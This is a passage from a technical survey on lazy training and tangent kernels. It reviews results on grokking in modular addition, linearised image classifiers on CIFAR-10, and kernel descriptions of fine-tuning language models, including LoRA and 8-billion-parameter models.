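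*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tracks the features of a ReLU network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 31. In all 20 runs, between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the network classified every training pair correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of the hidden layer's variation that depends only on a + b grew from about 0.02 to 0.12.

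They also fitted a fresh output layer to the hidden features at each stage, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so part of the delay came from the network's own output layer. Their optimiser takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. Their theorems assume that training starts from specially constructed weights, and they do not prove that training from random weights reaches them.

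In the three-stage account of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the network already has a perturbed version of the wave representation when the late improvement begins. Weight decay then removes the unneeded frequencies, so the late phase would consist mainly of pruning.

A more basic objection is that a delay can occur even when the features never change. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves this for ridge regression. For example, suppose a linear model has more features than samples, starts from large random weights, and is trained with weight decay of strength 0.001. The part of the weights that affects the training predictions fits quickly. Only weight decay changes the rest, which shrinks as exp(−0.001t) and so halves every 693 units of time. Until it has shrunk, it adds noise to predictions on new inputs.

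A late drop in test error is therefore not enough to show that a network has left the lazy regime. The evidence is stronger on modular addition. A model whose fixed features have the task's symmetry cannot reach a small squared error from a small fraction of the data, however long it trains, and Mohamadi and colleagues saw the kernel change.

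## Image classifiers and fine-tuned language models

Experiments on real data mostly compare the score of a network trained in the usual way with that of its linearisation trained on the same data. In modular addition, theorists can watch for the features that solve the task during training, but nobody knows the full set of such features for photographs or sentences.

### VGG-11 at output scales from 1 to 10⁷

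Chizat and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They subtracted the starting output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, so that it began as the zero function. They then multiplied the output by a scale factor α, using powers of ten from 1 to 10⁷, and trained each version for 70 passes through the data on the squared loss divided by α².

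Test accuracy dropped significantly as α grew and then levelled off. To check for laziness, the researchers measured the share of neurons that were on for the same test images before and after training. A share close to 100% is a strong sign that the network behaves like its linearisation. The lazy networks also had low training accuracy, so they were not overfitting.

A second experiment used wider networks to give the linearised models a better chance. VGG-11 had eight times as many channels per layer, and ResNet-18, another standard network, had seven times as many. At α = 10⁷, neurons stayed on or off for the same images throughout training. The table also lists other researchers' results for two linear methods with fixed features, one using random features and the other using hand-designed filters known as the scattering transform.

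| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Scattering features, fixed | not given | 82.3% |
| Random features, fixed | not given | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Lazy training lowered the VGG network's accuracy by 28 points and the ResNet's by 34. Both linearised networks also did much worse than the two methods with fixed features, so the lack of feature learning cannot explain the whole drop.

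### Slow directions in the linearised problem

Incomplete training may be another cause. A linearised network with many more parameters than labels should be able to fit its training data, yet these two classified only 55% and 61% of the training images correctly. The accuracies in the table are therefore those that gradient descent had reached, which may be well below the best possible with the tangent features.

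To find the reason, Chizat and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. They used the original VGG-11 and 500 images with ten outputs each, which gives a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix. The largest 0.2% of the eigenvalues, about ten, were roughly ten times larger than the rest, which fell off approximately as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank.

By the residual equation, each part of the training error shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, while the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. If the step size is one over the largest eigenvalue, a part whose eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller takes about 7,000 steps to halve. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so the slow directions seem to come from the linearised VGG network rather than the photographs.

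A linearised network designed to avoid this problem does better. Chizat and colleagues cite a result by Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), who reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation by computing the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. The architectures differ, so the result doesn't fully separate the effects of slow training and fixed features on the 28-point gap. It suggests that 61.7% understates what a convolutional tangent kernel can do, but 77.4% is still below the 84.2% of the random features and well below the trained networks.

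All these numbers date from 2019 or earlier. Chizat and colleagues left open whether variations on standard architectures could make linearised convolutional networks competitive.

### One photograph as the training set

A more recent comparison, in *Kernel Reboot* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026), uses a much smaller problem. The paper studies neural fields, which are networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Fitting one image is an ordinary regression problem, with two input coordinates and one training example per pixel. The network had five hidden layers of 256 neurons.

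They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels each time the mean squared error falls tenfold. On a photograph of a flower, 1,000 steps of ordinary training gave 32.1 decibels. The tangent-kernel model, stopped at the equivalent of 1,000 steps, gave 18.9, which is about 21 times the squared error. Solving the regression for the infinitely wide network exactly gave 101.8, an almost perfect copy. The kernel can therefore represent the picture, but gradient descent on the linearised problem approaches that solution slowly, much as it did on CIFAR-10.

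The ranking changed when Mallak and colleagues hid a disc in the middle of the photograph and asked both methods to fill it in. The kernel's squared error was about half the network's, both over the whole image and inside the hole. But the kernel filled the hole with a blur, while the network produced flower-like texture, which they judged visually better. The kernel could have the lower error despite its worse-looking picture because squared error favours a blur when the details are unpredictable.

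They also tested how a better starting point affects the linearised model. On images of handwritten digits, plain kernel regression scored about 11 decibels. A linearised update from starting weights learned on other digits scored 18 to 19, which means its squared error was five to six times smaller. A hybrid method that refines the update non-linearly exceeded 32 decibels after 50 steps. The trained starting point greatly improved the linearised model, but letting the model leave the linear regime helped more.

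### Why images are a poor test of the sphere theorems

These accuracy gaps do not measure the d^(l−1) bounds. A CIFAR-10 image consists of d = 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 images, which is between d and d² (9.4 million). If the images were spread evenly over a sphere, a rotation-invariant kernel would learn only the linear part of the target from that many samples.

Real images break both assumptions behind that prediction. Their effective dimension is much smaller than 3,072, and convolutional kernels are not rotation-invariant.

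Measuring the exponent would require varying d while keeping the degree of the target function fixed. Nobody knows the degree of the function that maps a photograph to its class, and changing the resolution changes more than d. The Fashion-MNIST test by Ghorbani and colleagues comes closer, because the added noise raises the effective dimension without changing the labels.

In the CIFAR-10 table, the linearised networks trained badly, while the standard ones fitted nearly every training image. This is evidence against using the convergence theorems to explain why real networks train so well, since those theorems guarantee only that a wide enough lazy network fits its training data exponentially fast. Chizat and colleagues conclude that the wide networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit.

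### Fully connected networks that do better when lazy

Lazy training can do better than feature learning on images when the networks have no convolutions. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two regimes for very wide fully connected networks on several benchmark image sets. A lazy classifier trained with the exact infinite-width tangent kernel had lower test error than a feature-learning classifier that averaged the predictions of width-1,000 networks trained from different random starts.

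Their explanation starts from how many neurons the trained network uses. Weight decay on a very wide ReLU network amounts to a penalty on the sum of the absolute output weights. If the best fit to n training points under this penalty is unique, it uses at most n distinct neurons. They assume uniqueness and support it with a standard argument. They found similarly sparse solutions with plain gradient descent and no penalty when the starting weights were small.

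Both trained models are therefore sums of about n terms. In the sparse network, each term is a ReLU neuron, which has a kink along an entire plane. In the lazy model, each term is a kernel function centred on a training point. This function is an average over infinitely many neurons, which smooths out most of the kinks. If the target is smooth, the sparse network's kinks are errors that it can remove only by adding neurons, which requires more data.

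Petrini and colleagues made this quantitative for random targets on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A parameter ν sets the smoothness of the target, and the squared difference between its values at two nearby points shrinks like their distance to the power 2ν. The test error falls as n^(−β), with

- β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel;
- β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the network that learns features.

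For d = 10 and a very smooth target, the exponents are 2.22 for the lazy model and 1.33 for the other network, so ten times as much data divides their errors by about 170 and 20, respectively. If ν is at most (d + 2)/2, the two exponents are equal. These rates come from asymptotic arguments and were checked numerically.

This result is consistent with the earlier sections, where full training did better. There the target depended on a few directions, and a sparse network could align its neurons with them. Here the target varies in the same way in every direction, so no small set of neurons is especially useful. The limits also differ, since Petrini and colleagues hold d fixed and let n grow, while the degree-by-degree theorems let d grow and keep n at a fixed power of d.

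The condition ν > (d + 2)/2 is hard to meet in high dimensions. At d = 100, lazy training gets a better exponent only for extremely smooth functions, those with ν above 51. Images may satisfy a weaker condition that has the same effect. Slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes its class, so a good classifier should be nearly constant under such deformations. Petrini and colleagues found that the lazy predictor changed less than the feature-learning one under small deformations of real images, which they call a plausible reason for its better accuracy. Modern architectures, by contrast, do benefit from learning features on images.

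### Fine-tuning from a pre-trained start

Fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it a little further on a specific task. There is good reason to expect this second stage to be lazy even though the first was not, because the criterion κ is proportional to the starting error, which is often small for a pre-trained model.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They call a task natural if the pre-trained network's error signal on it, before any fine-tuning, goes to zero as the network gets wider. Fine-tuning on a natural task is lazy in the limit of infinite width. The argument applies to transformers and does not need random starting weights.

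Whether a task is natural depends on how the user presents it. To classify a film review, the user can append "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible". This prompt turns classification into the fill-in-the-blank problem that the model was pre-trained on. The user can instead attach a new output layer, which initially contains no information about the task.

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They drew five random training sets per task, and on each set they fine-tuned the model and also ran a kernel method with the tangent kernel at the pre-trained weights. The table gives test accuracies for some of the tasks with 64 examples per class and plain stochastic gradient descent.

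| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel at the pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Entailment between sentences (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Entailment between sentences (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

By their count, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. With a new output layer instead of a prompt, it fell up to 16 points behind the fine-tuned model on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt.

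A kernel can perform as well as fine-tuning without describing what fine-tuning does. Malladi and colleagues therefore also tested the two properties that define laziness. They checked whether the first-order expansion, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement, and whether the kernel had changed much. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and the first is lenient, since a linearised model can miss nearly half of the improvement and still pass.

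The kernel's failures may come from poor prompts. The TREC prompt is little more than a colon, and the word "Maybe" makes the MNLI and SNLI prompts ungrammatical. But prompts do not explain everything. The kernel does poorly on MNLI and SNLI even though the pre-trained model starts well above chance. On two other entailment tasks, the model starts near chance, yet the kernel does about as well as fine-tuning. The kernel also works on AG News, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser isn't lazy there, probably because the best learning rate is large enough to take the model out of the linear regime.

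Adam needs a different kernel because, early in training, it moves each parameter by a nearly fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. This kernel replaces one of the two gradients in the inner product with its signs. Malladi and colleagues prove this only for early training, and cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

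The dimension-dependent lower bounds do not apply to a pre-trained language model's kernel, because they assume features chosen without knowledge of the target. The model's tangent features already carry information about sentiment, because its training text includes people praising and condemning films. On SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, the kernel reaches 88.3% accuracy with only 32 training examples, 16 per class. Much of that accuracy comes from the pre-trained model itself, which does far better than chance before it has seen any examples.

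### Low-rank adapters

Many users fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA). The method freezes each weight matrix W, adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. B starts random and A starts at zero.

The tangent features explain why this can work as well as training all the weights. Since A starts at zero, changing B has no effect on the output at first. The derivative with respect to A is Bᵀ times the derivative with respect to W, which is a random projection of the original tangent features. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if their dimension is large enough, so the kernel hardly changes. Malladi and colleagues prove this, but note that it explains the success of adapters only where fine-tuning is already lazy.

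Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested how close an adapter stays to its linearisation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance between the parameters and their starting values. Their bound on how far the parameters move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to 1/λ with it. The table shows their results on SST-2.

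| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the parameters | Gap between the outputs of the two models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the model closer to its linearisation with little loss of accuracy. Their results support this for strong penalties, but a mild penalty widened the gap between the two models' outputs even though it shortened the distance the parameters moved by more than a third. On their other task in this test, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the strongest penalty cut the distance by 71% but the gap by only 28%. The parameters can evidently stay close to their starting values while the outputs still differ noticeably from those of the linearised model.

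They also asked whether the kernel at the start of fine-tuning can predict the result. They computed its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both, from 32 training examples. Across tasks, a higher condition number generally went with lower accuracy, but within a task it was a poor predictor. On a set of Yelp reviews, two choices of trainable layers and weights gave condition numbers of 4,167 and 39 but accuracies of 88.24% and 88.23%. They attribute this to keeping the constant fixed when it should change with the number and kind of trainable parameters.

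### Kernels of larger models

For models with billions of parameters, the evidence is mostly about whether the kernel stays the same. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. They compared the kernel matrix before fine-tuning with the matrix after each of ten passes through the data. The cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices are proportional, was above 0.99 in most cases and rarely below 0.98.

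The result held both for adapters and for training all the weights, and on one task it held for up to 50 passes. Training diverged when the learning rate was 100 times higher than usual.

Cosine similarity ignores changes in the kernel's overall size, though, and Wang, Liu and colleagues say this size does change. Their theorem treats fine-tuning as training with the starting kernel plus an error term. Even at a similarity of 0.99, the bound on that term is about 14% of the kernel's size.

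A few large eigenvalues can also dominate the cosine similarity. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) reports the effective rank of tangent kernels, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, in three language models including LLaMA-3-8B. For the model's output at one position in the text at a time, the effective rank was between 1.5 and 5.2. For example, a kernel with one eigenvalue of 1 and forty of 0.0125 has an effective rank of 1.5. If fine-tuning replaced only the forty small directions with entirely different ones, the cosine similarity would still be 0.994.

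Wang, Liu and colleagues used the kernel to pick, from 1.8 million general examples, the 9,000 whose tangent features best matched those of 1,000 examples from a specialised field. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on both sets gave an average score of 76.6 on eight tests, against 68.7 for the specialised examples alone and 67.9 before fine-tuning. This shows that the starting kernel can help identify useful training data. They did not train the linearised model, so its accuracy on these tasks is unknown.

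Kowsher and Chen used the kernel to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally sends gradients back through every position of a text, and storing the intermediate values takes up most of the memory. In models that read from left to right, each position has access to everything before it. Under some conditions on the hidden states, their kernel analysis implies that sending gradients through the last position alone can produce any predictions on the training data that sending them through all positions can.

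In practice, one position was not enough. With the last 100 to 500 positions in left-to-right models, the method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all settings and used up to 19% less memory in total. The extra positions were needed partly because of the kernel's conditioning, which also held back the linearised VGG network. The kernel analysis covers what training can eventually reach, but the number of positions needed in a limited number of steps also depends on how well-conditioned the kernel is, and the conditioning kept improving with more positions. Kowsher and Chen found that the mean drift of the weights in LLaMA-3-8B stayed below 0.011 in every group of parameters, but they treat the kernel as a guide to design, not an exact description of training.
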